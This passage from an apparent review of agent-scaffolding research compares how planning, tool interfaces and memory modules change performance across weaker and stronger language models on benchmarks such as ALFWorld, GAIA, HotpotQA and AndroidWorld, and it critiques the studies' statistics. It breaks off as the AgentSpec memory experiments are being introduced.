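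*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs. It saves the programs that work in a skill library, and later programs can call them. The ablations removed or replaced six parts of the system one at a time, including the skill library, the agent's check of its own work, and the model that wrote the code, where GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4.

*Odyssey* (2024) tested a later Minecraft agent with and without its library. The agent ran on a model with 8 billion parameters and had to explore the game without instructions. Without the library, the model usually could not write code that ran. The planner was also indispensable in the same ablation. The plotted results carry 50% confidence intervals, which miss the true average about half the time, so small differences between versions are unreliable.

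A model that has learned to program for Minecraft does not need most of such a skill library. The *Odyssey* result therefore shows that an 8-billion-parameter model needed the skills, but it does not show whether a stronger model would.

### How much training was a scaffold worth?

A gain of 11 points on HumanEval is hard to compare with one of 26 points on ALFWorld. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with a scaffold, C′ is the estimated training computation that a model of the same family would need to reach that score without the scaffold. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the scaffold raised the benchmark score as much as five times the training computation would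 have.

Chain-of-thought prompting is the simplest example. On GSM8K, worked steps improved the 62-billion-parameter PaLM by more than moving to the 540-billion version did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times the computation (540/62), and the gain from worked steps is about 9. For agents, Davidson and colleagues used LATS, a program that has a model try many actions, score them and search for the best sequence. GPT-3.5 inside LATS beat plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, and they estimated that GPT-4 had taken ten times more computation to train, so the gain is more than 10. Running LATS cost about 80 times as much as a single answer. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which also included tool use and fine-tuning, had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

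Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had low confidence in the individual figures. When more training barely improves a benchmark, the unit exaggerates the value of any scaffold that does. On HotpotQA they put the gain from LATS over ReAct at a factor of about 400, because LATS added 39 points and GPT-4 scored 15 points higher than GPT-3.5 (10^(39/15) ≈ 400). Had GPT-4 been only 5 points better, the same 39 points would have given a factor of about 60 million. Wei and colleagues thought that worked steps help most where extra size alone helps least, which is where the unit exaggerates. The unit also has no meaning for tasks that a bare model can't do at all, such as browsing the web, so Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for most agents.

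In 2023, some researchers reasonably expected scaffolds to matter more as models grew, because larger models had often gained more from them.

### Which part of ReAct did the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, returned to ALFWorld with newer models and changed the worked examples in the prompt piece by piece. They ran the two GPT-3.5 models on 134 games, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 60 to save money. One variant moved all the thoughts to the start of each example, before the actions. Another replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock phrase with no information about the task. A third kept the thoughts but took both examples from a different type of task, such as examining an object when the agent had to put one away. The table gives the percentage of games each model completed.

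| Model | Original ReAct prompt | Thoughts moved to the start | Placebo thoughts | Examples from another type of job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-instruct | 44.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Verma and colleagues concluded that ReAct's performance comes from the resemblance between the examples and the task, which lets the model copy a pattern, rather than from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the content of the thoughts. The last column is strong evidence that resemblance matters, because every model's performance collapsed when the examples showed the wrong type of job, even though the types share most of their actions. Smaller changes could also hurt. When Verma and colleagues put synonyms for the objects into the examples ("cupboard" for "cabinet"), GPT-3.5-turbo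 fell to 1.6%, though GPT-3.5-instruct did slightly better. GPT-3.5-instruct fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two.

This undermines the original comparison less than Verma and colleagues suggest. Yao's acting-only baseline used the same examples as ReAct with the thoughts removed, so both agents had examples that resembled the task equally well. Resemblance can explain why both scored as high as they did, but not why ReAct scored 26 points higher. Verma and colleagues did not rerun the acting-only version, and their placebo is the closest substitute.

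The placebo result depends on the model. With empty thoughts, the three GPT models did about as well as before, or better. Claude 3 Opus, which had the highest score with the original prompt, fell from 34 games out of 60 to 18, a drop of about three standard errors. The content of the thoughts therefore clearly mattered only for the model that played best. Sixty games and a single run per prompt are weak evidence for a general rule, but the result conflicts with the idea that stronger models benefit less from written reasoning.

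The three GPT models gained 17 to 20 points when the thoughts were moved to the start, so that the example gave all its guidance before the first action. Such an example contains an explicit plan, so for those models the experiment is evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions and in favour of planning first. It also shows that a scaffold written for one model can work poorly for another. Yao and colleagues wrote their prompt for PaLM, which averaged 57% with it. GPT-4, a newer model, completed 23.3% of its games with the same format, and it did better with almost every change that Verma and colleagues made to the thoughts.

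### An early sign of a smaller gain

Chain-of-thought prompting was also among the first of these techniques to look less valuable on newer models. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate with more recent models than PaLM, they got much lower compute-equivalent gains. They explain that Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, so its extra computation improved it less than it should have, which made the worked steps look better by comparison. This explanation has little to do with models learning to reason unaided. A compute-equivalent gain can therefore fall while the prompting adds as many correct answers as before.

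Reasoning models later changed the baseline. Wei and colleagues measured the gain from showing steps in a model's examples against the direct answers it gave without them. A reasoning model writes out its steps whether or not the prompt shows any. If asking such a model to think step by step adds little, the reason may be that its baseline answers already include written reasoning.

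## Experiments that add a plan or a stricter procedure

Most early studies tried one new scaffold on one or two models. Newer experiments test weak and strong models with the same scaffolds on the same tasks, so they can show whether plans help less as models improve. Their results conflict. Scaffolds with a planning stage raised a strong Claude model's score by up to 28 points on one benchmark, but instructions to plan mostly lowered weaker models' scores on others.

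### Three scaffolds and five models on GAIA

A typical GAIA question requires an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds over several steps. Starace preregistered his study, publishing his predictions and analysis plan before collecting any data. He predicted that the performance of the strongest models from three companies (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.5) would vary less between scaffolds than that of two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. In each scaffold, each model attempted 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest level, and 86 from Level 2, three times each.

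One scaffold was the ordinary ReAct loop. In another, planner-actor-rater, the same model plays all three roles. The planner writes a short list of steps, the actor carries them out with tools, and the rater either accepts the answer or sends it back to the planner, which revises the plan. In planner-then-executor, the model writes one detailed plan without access to tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt, with no further turn for the planner.

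The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in a correct answer. It leaves out 314 attempts that failed because of a software fault.

| Model | Level | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 45.9 | 48.3 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 66.0 | 78.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1 | 83.0 | 80.7 | 83.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 78.6 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
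| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 81.1 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

At Level 1, the scaffold gap among the Claude models shrank as the models got stronger, from 0.25 for Haiku to 0.13 for Sonnet and 0.03 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. At Level 2 it did not shrink, with gaps of 0.26, 0.22 and 0.28. In his logistic regression, scaffold effects differed significantly between models (p < 0.0001), but most of the other models gained less from the planning scaffolds than Opus did. He concluded that the gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve. The 95% intervals for the Level 2 gaps overlap heavily (0.17 to 0.36 for Haiku, 0.13 to 0.33 for Sonnet and 0.21 to 0.36 for Opus), so the data fit a constant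 gap at least as well as a growing one.

Haiku's large gap at Level 1 arises because planner-then-executor halved its score, while planner-actor-rater barely changed it. Comparing planner-actor-rater with ReAct measures the gain more directly. At Level 2, Haiku gained 19 points, Sonnet 22 and Opus 28, and the scaffold removed 28%, 46% and 63% of their failures respectively. If headroom determined the gain, Haiku would have gained the most, because it had the most failures to repair. Within the Claude family, this is the clearest case of complementarity in any of the experiments here. The pattern does not hold outside that family. Planner-actor-rater added 6 points for Gemini and 1.5 for GPT-5.5, and neither gain is distinguishable from zero.

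Headroom fits the Level 1 results better. Opus already answered 83% of those questions correctly in the plain loop, and neither planning scaffold changed its score by more than 3 points. Headroom also explains why another of Starace's predictions failed. He expected planner-then-executor to help most on questions that come with a document, such as a spreadsheet or a PDF. Only 16 questions came with one, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all the Level 2 questions among them correctly with ReAct, so a plan could not raise their scores there.

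### How much of the GAIA result comes from the plan

The ReAct agent had different tools from the two planning scaffolds, which makes comparisons with it less reliable. It used the benchmark's standard agent, which comes with a web browser, whereas the planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace had intended to give all three the same tools and lists the difference as a limitation. Averaged over the five models, the ReAct agent made 22.0 tool calls per Level 2 attempt, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner-then-executor. Browsing page by page may account for some of the ReAct agent's extra calls, and perhaps for some of its lost points.

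The two planning scaffolds shared the same tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of the procedure. In this comparison, Starace's original prediction holds up much better among the Claude models. At Level 2, planner-actor-rater beat planner-then-executor by 26.2 points for Haiku, 3.5 for Sonnet and 1.3 for Opus, and only Haiku's difference is too large to easily attribute to chance. At Level 1, the differences were 25.0, −0.5 and −2.9 points, respectively.

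A likely reason for Haiku's trouble is that it writes its only plan before seeing any search results, whereas in planner-actor-rater the rater can send the work back. Sonnet and Opus may write plans good enough to need no revision. Gemini doesn't fit this pattern, since it did 10.9 points better at Level 2 with the plan it could not revise. Both scaffolds begin with a written plan, so comparing them cannot show how much having a plan helps.

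The software fault affects only the Claude results. When a page fetch failed, Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the company's published software could not read. All 314 affected attempts were in the planning scaffolds. If these attempts count as failures, the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus become 0.23, 0.07 and 0.13 at Level 1 and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.14 at Level 2. Starace treats the figures without them as the corrected ones, but leaving them out probably makes the planning scaffolds look better than they are. He traced the fault to attempts in which compaction had removed earlier web addresses from the context, and compaction happens in long attempts, which tend to be the hard ones.

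Planner-actor-rater would have added 14 points for Opus at Level 2 if all the missing attempts had failed, and 31 if all had succeeded. The range is 10 to 26 points for Sonnet and 11 to 27 for Haiku. So planner-actor-rater, together with its search tool, helped all three Claude models on the harder questions, but the ranges overlap too much to rank the models by how much they gained.

The gap statistic has another weakness for models near the top. It subtracts the lowest of three scores from the highest, so it can never be negative, random variation alone makes it positive, and its interval would nearly always exclude zero. Starace describes GPT-5.5's Level 2 gap of 0.06 as a borderline case whose interval narrowly excludes zero, but none of his direct comparisons between two scaffolds shows a reliable difference for the model. He worked alone, though he has released his code so that others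 can repeat the analysis.

### When an instruction to plan gets in the way

Starace's scaffolds gave the model a separate turn for planning. Liu only instructed the model to work out, before each action, what information it still needed, how best to find it and how the known facts connect. Liu tested all 32 combinations of this planning instruction and the other four components (tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection), running each on 100 HotpotQA questions and 100 GSM8K word problems.

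With every combination available, Liu could calculate the Shapley value of planning, a measure from game theory that averages the effect of adding one component over all the settings in which it could be added. If S is any set of the other four components and v(S) is the score with that set, the value is

φ(planning) = Σ_S [ |S|! (4 − |S|)! / 5! ] × [ v(S with planning) − v(S) ]

The weights make each size of S, from zero to four components, count equally. HotpotQA is scored by F1, which measures from 0 to 1 how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. For Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, planning had a value of −0.029 on HotpotQA and −0.057 on GSM8K. Tool use had a value of +0.177 on HotpotQA, far more than everything else combined.

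The average is less informative about working agents than it appears. The tool component contains the command for submitting an answer, so the half of the 32 combinations that lack it score close to zero. Planning alone scored 0.010 and the bare model 0.047, but this difference hardly matters because neither agent could submit an answer. In the eight pairs of combinations that include tools, adding the instruction to plan lowered F1 by an average of 0.032 (about 15%) for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.018 (about 4%) for the 70-billion-parameter one. This is consistent with planning interfering less as the model grows.

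Some of the harm from planning disappeared over repeated runs. In the first run of the 8-billion-parameter model, planning cut the score of the agent with tools from 0.284 to 0.204. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the average was 0.233 without planning and 0.222 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. Planning did more harm when the prompt already included tools, structured reasoning and reflection, lowering the ten-run average from 0.220 to 0.170. Asking a small model to plan, analyse its evidence and review its progress at every step seems to burden it more than any one of these requests does.

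The effect was larger on GSM8K, where the 8-billion-parameter model solved 42% of the problems with the other four components and 24% once Liu added planning. Adding structured reasoning and reflection to tools alone raised its accuracy from 22% to 43%. These figures come from single runs. The set-up also gave planning little chance to help, because the agent had at most four steps of at most 256 tokens each, and a model that uses much of that on a plan may not reach its answer.

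Liu also tested whether prompt length alone was to blame by replacing components with meaningless text of the same length. Agents given these padded prompts scored 0.02 to 0.03, about the same as agents without tools, so the padding seems to have replaced the tools too. The test therefore gives little evidence of how a longer prompt affects an agent that has tools.

The penalty for using all five components instead of the best smaller set was 32% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 19% for the 70-billion-parameter one. The 19% figure comes from one run and is not statistically significant. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the penalty was below 1%, and every combination Liu tried scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Liu suggests that capable models reach a plateau where extra components neither help nor harm.

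Claude Haiku 4.5 was also tested in Starace's experiment, where changing the scaffold moved its score by about 25 points. Whether a model has reached such a plateau therefore depends on the task and the scaffold as well as the model. On HotpotQA, the components did not fix Haiku's mistakes. Its F1 of 0.4 left plenty of room to improve, so a lack of headroom cannot explain the flat result.

### More procedure and the format of the answer

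In *It's Not the Capability*, Cho (2026) varied the amount of procedure in a prompt while keeping the task the same. The benchmark, HEAT-24, has 24 small office and programming tasks, such as correcting a configuration file or returning facts from a document in JSON, a strict data format. The light prompt had two lines, one giving a role and the other the task. The balanced prompt added a process of planning, executing, checking and responding, and a list of the files the model could change. The strict prompt set out six stages, from preliminary checks to a final report, with success criteria and instructions for verifying the work. Six models did every task once under each prompt, for a total of 432 runs. The table gives the number of tasks each model completed out of 24.

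| Model | Light | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 | 14 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, with reasoning on | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23 | 23 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 0 | 14 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemma 4, 2 billion parameters | 22 | 22 | 22 |

Cho tested the common assumption that stronger models need less procedure and concluded that no such simple rule holds. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Cho classes as a frontier chat model, completed seven to nine fewer tasks when the prompt asked for more process. All of its failures under the two longer prompts were format violations. It still completed every task that required editing or repairing a file, but under the strict prompt it failed all four tasks that asked it to look something up and return JSON. Cho's explanation is that a long list of stages leads the model to describe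 each one, but the program checking its answer accepts only the data.

This interference is weak evidence about planning, because a human reader might well have accepted many of the rejected answers, and a harness that kept the reasoning separate from the final answer might avoid the problem. HEAT-24 is also a weak test of agents. The prompt contained all twelve files, and the model replied without calling tools, so a plan had no later actions to guide.

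Cho's other main result, that the strictest procedure suited the reasoning model best, has thin evidence behind it. Qwen3.5-122B completed 22 tasks with the strict prompt and 21 with the light one, a difference of one task in a single run. Its lower score with the balanced prompt, 18, could also be chance. The result for the two-billion-parameter Qwen model is much stronger. That model went from completing no tasks to completing 14 when Cho added a short process and a list of permitted files, then dropped to one when the process grew longer.

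Cho sorted the models into four tiers, but three of the tiers contain only one model each, so comparing any two of those tiers compares only two models. The fourth tier contains the three small models, which behaved quite differently from one another. Gemma did as well as models about sixty times its size, and the choice of prompt made little difference to its results. Size alone is a poor predictor of how much procedure a model needs. Cho attributes this to the quality of each model's training to follow instructions.

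### A scratchpad and a tidier set of tools

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, tested scaffolds inside a real agent loop on 65 software issues. They used three models: Qwen3-Coder-30B (a coding model with about 30 billion parameters), Kimi K2.5 (a larger open model) and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model attempted every issue ten times under each of six arrangements of tools, for 11,700 runs in total. In the baseline, the agent could only type commands into a shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. The other five arrangements added almost no abilities and mainly changed how the agent used the ones it had.

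Two of the additions resemble the written notes and plans of older scaffolds. One was a scratchpad tool where the agent could write any thoughts it liked. The other was a hypothesis tracker, where it could record a suspected cause of the bug, state its confidence and later mark the idea as right or wrong. A third setup added separate tools for searching the code, viewing part of a file, replacing text and creating a file, so the agent no longer had to write a shell command for each job.

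The average success rates were similar in all six arrangements, so Xu and colleagues also measured consistency with pass^9, the chance that nine attempts at an issue all succeed. With ten attempts per issue, an issue counts as 1 if the agent solved it ten times, 0.1 if it solved it nine times, and 0 otherwise.

| Model | Shell only | Separate tools | Scratchpad | Hypothesis tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
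| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.249 | 0.265 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

The separate tools made all three models more consistent, and the weakest one gained most. Its pass^9 rose almost fivefold from a very low base, which on 65 issues is equivalent to going from about one reliably solved issue to about six. Sonnet's rise is equivalent to going from 16 to 18. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for the two open models with 30 attempts per issue and found gains of 0.060 for Qwen and 0.016 for Kimi, so those two results are fairly secure. They did not repeat it for Sonnet.

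The stronger models may have gained less because they made few of the errors that the separate tools prevent. With only a shell, Qwen made 3.11 mistakes per run in dealing with its environment, such as malformed commands and edits that left a program unable to run, while Kimi made 0.35 and Sonnet 0.54. The separate tools cut Qwen's broken edits from 1.64 per run to 0.19 and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Kimi and Sonnet had little headroom on these errors. Sonnet still failed many issues, so its overall score had headroom, but most of those failures had causes that a better editing tool could not fix. Xu and colleagues did not directly test whether fewer such errors caused the greater consistency.

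Separate tools also made the stronger models use more tokens, because Kimi and Sonnet often did several jobs in a single shell command and the tools split these into more turns. Letting the agent write its actions as Python programs cut the number of steps by up to 41.6% and the tokens by up to 56.3%. A strong model can use a freer interface like this to save work, but a weak one makes more mistakes with it. Sonnet was as consistent with Python as with the shell, while Qwen's pass^9 fell from 0.020 to 0.002.

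The scratchpad, by contrast, helped none of the models, weak or strong. When Xu and colleagues read what the agents wrote in it, they found much the same reasoning that the agents already wrote without it. Agents with the hypothesis tracker rarely considered several rival hypotheses at once. The ReAct loop already lets a model write between actions, so the scratchpad adds nothing new. Both tools only stored text and, unlike the planner's instructions in Starace's scaffolds, did not make the agent follow it. Xu and colleagues limit their conclusion to such lightweight aids.

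### Scaffolds built for a weaker and a stronger model

A person wrote the scaffold in all of the experiments above, but *AI4AI at Test-Time* had strong models write it. A builder model received 5% of the questions with their answers, wrote a program around a weaker target model, and tested and revised the program before a final run on the full set. The questions come from four benchmarks and are about what the characters in a story believe, want or will do. Five builders wrote programs for both GPT-5.4-mini and a stronger target, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the two targets can be compared directly.

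With a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 48.8% to 75.0%, and Gemini's rose from 76.1% to 87.1%. The weaker target gained 26 points and the stronger one 11, but the shares of failures removed were much closer, at 51% and 46%. Across all combinations of builder, target and benchmark, the gain correlated strongly with the target's failure rate without a scaffold (r = 0.75). Some of that correlation is a ceiling effect, because a target that fails less often has less room to improve.

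The best scaffold for each target model allows a stricter test. GPT-5.4-mini's best scaffold corrected 1,717 of the model's 3,900 answers, about 88% of the failures, and spoiled 105 that had been right, about 5% of the successes. With these two rates and Gemini's higher starting score, the gain formula predicts a gain of about 18.5 points. Gemini's best scaffold added 18.2 points on the same questions. Different builders wrote the two scaffolds, so the close match is partly luck, but the stronger model had fewer failures to fix, which is enough to explain why it gained less.

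The gain is also weaker evidence of better reasoning than its size suggests, because the better scaffolds answered many questions with ordinary code, without consulting the target. On BigToM, the benchmark whose questions follow the most regular pattern, code or fixed rules answered about 94% of questions for GPT-5.4-mini. Both targets started near 50% on BigToM and gained about 40 points, as one would expect if code answered most of the questions. Scaffolds that told the target to reason step by step were only 0.7 points more accurate on average than those that did not. These results therefore support the headroom explanation for scaffolds that take over part of the task, but they are weak evidence about scaffolds that ask a model to plan.

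Scaffolds interfered only with the stronger target, Gemini. It scored lower with a scaffold than without one in 9 of the 20 combinations of builder and benchmark, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in none. The losses were on the benchmarks where Gemini was already good, and averaged 4 points on one where it had scored 82% and 2 points on one where it had scored 98%. Builders seem to have anticipated some of this, because they left more of the questions to Gemini than to GPT-5.4-mini.

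### Reasoning switched on or off

Reasoning settings might explain some of the disagreement between these experiments. Starace had intended to let every model reason before answering, but in pilot runs the cost varied unpredictably between providers, so he ran the study without reasoning. An agent that cannot reason at length before it acts may benefit from a planning stage mainly because it gets a chance to think. If so, Opus with reasoning on would gain less from a written plan than the 28 points it gained at Level 2.

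Starace may not have turned reasoning off for every model. He set no reasoning option, relied on the evaluation software to treat that as "off", and did not record any thinking text. If Google's or OpenAI's default settings allowed their models to reason a little anyway, that would help to explain why Gemini and GPT-5.5 gained so much less than Opus from planner-actor-rater. His logs are not enough to confirm this or rule it out.

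Other results suggest that reasoning is not the whole explanation. Liu's Llama models do not have a reasoning mode, so a planning instruction should have helped them most, yet it mostly lowered their scores. Cho's Qwen3.5-122B did reason before each answer, and its results with the strict procedure and the light prompt differed by at most one task. It answered faster with the strict procedure, averaging 23.3 seconds instead of 35.4. Cho suggests that explicit success criteria shortened its reasoning. If so, a procedure may save a reasoning model time even when it adds no successes.

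None of these experiments ran the same model on the same tasks with reasoning on and then off, so the question remains open. A good way to settle it would be to run Opus on GAIA in a ReAct loop and in planner-actor-rater, using the same tools in both and testing each with reasoning on and off. If the plan substitutes for reasoning, its gain should mostly disappear when reasoning is on, but the gain should remain if it comes from checking the work and changing course. Starace's data give some support to the second explanation. When a tool call failed during a Level 2 question, agents in the ReAct loop still reached the right answer in 38% of attempts, compared with 57% in planner-actor-rater and 51% in planner-then-executor.

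## Experiments that add a memory module

The scratchpad that Xu and colleagues tested only stored text. A memory module also puts stored text back into the model's prompt, either at every turn or when the harness selects it as relevant. Four studies from 2026 compared agents with such a module to agents with a simpler one or none, and the results range from clearly worse performance to a tenfold reduction in error. Much of this variation comes from what the agent could see without the module.

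### Notes on top of a full transcript

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) gave ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model attempted every task three times in a plain ReAct loop and three times in the same loop with a scratchpad, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

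Agents often finish only part of a long task, so Khanal and colleagues gave partial credit. They split each task into three to six subtasks and gave subtask i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. The score of a run is

GDS = Σ_i w_i × 1[subtask i completed correctly]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the agent completed the subtask and 0 if it did not. GDS stands for "graceful degradation score". In one task, the agent has to repair a program that sends its database far too many queries. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but damages the data and fails the tests scores 0.60, although a pass-or-fail measure would give it nothing.

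The scratchpad added one tool to the loop, which let the agent save notes. The harness inserted all saved notes into the general instructions at every later turn. The agent also kept its conversation history, so the notes mostly repeated what was already in its context.

Each note used one of the agent's 70 steps and part of its input budget, since the harness stopped runs that exceeded 120,000 input tokens. If that budget counts the input of every request, as seems likely, a 100-token note written at step 10 of a 40-step run uses 3,000 tokens over the remaining 30 steps.

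The table gives average scores on the 198 tasks that would take a person at least half an hour. The last column is calculated from the rounded scores.

| Model | Without notes | With notes | Change | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 | 3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 | −0.14 | 16% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 0.76 | 0.73 | −0.03 | 4% |
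| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.58 | −0.13 | 18% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 | −0.01 | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.58 | 0.55 | −0.03 | 5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 | −0.08 | 22% |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.26 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 22% |

None of the ten models improved with a memory module. Khanal and colleagues count six as hurt and four as unaffected, but they classify the same loss of 0.03 as neutral for DeepSeek V3 and harmful for GLM-4.5 Air and Llama 3.3. Only four models lost more than 0.03. The pass rates for each group of 99 long tasks mostly had margins of error of 7 to 10 points, so the small losses could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for all ten models failing to gain, and the average loss was about 0.05.

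Khanal and colleagues suggest that the harm falls mainly on middling models, which are capable enough to use the scratchpad but not to handle its overhead. The table only partly supports this. They count Kimi K2.5, which lost the most, as middling here but elsewhere group it with DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 at the frontier of open models. Kimi also had the highest pass rate of the ten on long software tasks. Llama 3.1 8B lost little because its score was already low, but proportionally it lost as much as Qwen3 30B and Mistral Nemo. Five models lost 16% to 23% of their scores and the other five lost 5% or less, and both groups include strong and weak models.

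How often a model uses the scratchpad may matter more than how strong the model is. The scratchpad was optional, so it would add almost no overhead for a model that rarely called it. Counting the notes written in each run would test this.

The ranking of losses was also unstable between the pilot and the full study. On the pilot's 19 tasks, the largest losses fell on two of the stronger models, Llama 3.3 70B (0.13) and Qwen3 32B (0.09), while Mistral Nemo gained 0.05. In the full study, Llama and Qwen3 lost almost nothing and Nemo lost 0.06. The finding that holds up is that these notes did not help on long tasks. It applies to agents that still have their transcript, and Khanal and colleagues did not test the strongest proprietary models.

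### A playbook for phone agents

In *MAPLE*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate memory in agents that operate an Android phone. MAPLE has two stores. Its working memory holds facts for the current task, such as a phone number to carry from one app to another, and starts empty on every task. Its playbook collects general facts about how apps behave, such as what a certain icon opens, which a model writes by comparing the screen before and after each action. MAPLE also makes the agent predict the next screen before it acts. The baseline was M3A, an earlier phone agent, with the same style of prompt but none of these three additions.

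The experiments used two benchmarks. AndroidWorld has 116 tasks in 20 apps. MobileWorld has 161 tasks, which are longer and often span several apps. In 44 of them, the user leaves out information that the agent must ask for. The AndroidWorld columns give success rates, and the MobileWorld columns give the number of tasks completed, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | MobileWorld, baseline | MobileWorld, MAPLE | Change (tasks) | AndroidWorld, baseline | AndroidWorld, MAPLE | Change (points) |
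|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 23 | 45 | +22 | 45.3% | 51.7% | +6.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 41 | 45 | +4 | 55.6% | 60.8% | +5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 51 | 63 | +12 | 59.0% | 65.0% | +6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86 | 97 | +11 | 71.6% | 75.9% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 101 | 96 | −5 | 77.0% | 80.0% | +3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 102 | 102 | 0 | 77.6% | 81.9% | +4.3 |

MAPLE improved every model's score on AndroidWorld. The weaker models gained slightly more points, but MAPLE removed 12% of Gemma's failures and 19% of Opus's, so the weaker models' greater room for improvement is enough to explain their larger gains. These gains may be a little inflated, because Wang and colleagues judge 13 of the 116 tasks to be broken or impractical for an agent. In a separate comparison using Gemini 3.1 Flash, MAPLE's net gain was four tasks, two of which were among those 13.

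A lack of room for improvement cannot explain the MobileWorld results, because Opus and Gemini 3.6 Flash still failed more than a third of the tasks. Wang and colleagues call these results the "scaffolding paradox". They argue that a strong model recovers from a confusing screen by exploring, and that the playbook's rules cut off the exploration that would have solved the hardest cases. They point out that both strong models took fewer steps with MAPLE, with Gemini 3.6 Flash's average falling from 21.7 to 20.4.

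Shorter runs are weak evidence for this explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash's runs also became about 6% shorter, yet it completed 11 more tasks. The model could also still explore with MAPLE. When Wang and colleagues tripled its step limit on AndroidWorld, it used 2.6 more steps on average and its success rate rose from 75.9% to 81.0%.

The playbook was also a fairly loose constraint. In their prompt, Wang and colleagues rank its tips below the goal, the evidence on the screen and general guidance, and they tell the agent to ignore a tip if it can see a simpler route. The playbook also returned only facts saved under the same generalised goal, so a task with a new kind of goal drew nothing from earlier tasks.

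Reasoning settings could instead explain why Gemini 3.6 Flash was the only model to complete fewer tasks with MAPLE in the main comparison. It ran at a medium setting, while Gemini 3 Flash ran at a high one. With a high thinking budget, Gemini 3 Flash-Lite completed 63 MobileWorld tasks with MAPLE and 51 without it, but with a minimal budget it completed 36 with MAPLE and 47 without. MAPLE therefore needs a model that can think about what the memory contains, so memory and reasoning are complementary. Gemini 3.6 Flash's loss could also be due to chance, because two runs of an unchanged agent could easily differ by five tasks out of 161.

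The four lighter models completed 49 extra tasks between them, and 28 of these came from the 44 tasks where the agent has to ask the user something. With the baseline, those models each completed between 3 and 23 of the 44, while Opus completed 27 and Gemini 3.6 Flash 28. The stronger models may have internalised the habit of keeping track of what they know and asking when something is missing, so an explicit list of facts helps them less.

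The exploration account remains possible, because the five tasks that Gemini 3.6 Flash lost were all ordinary navigation tasks, where exploring matters most. The published comparison changes the playbook, the working memory and the predictions at once, so it cannot show which of them helped the light models or hurt Gemini 3.6 Flash. Removing only the playbook would test the exploration account directly.

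### Raw histories and distilled lessons

The content of a memory can matter more than whether an agent has one. In *AgentSpec*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a framework that lets a researcher change the memory module while the model and the reasoning method stay the same. Their main test was DeliveryBench, a simulated city in which the agent works as a food courier. It chooses orders, rides between restaurants and customers, and keeps its scooter charged. The score is its hourly profit in dollars, averaged over three runs.

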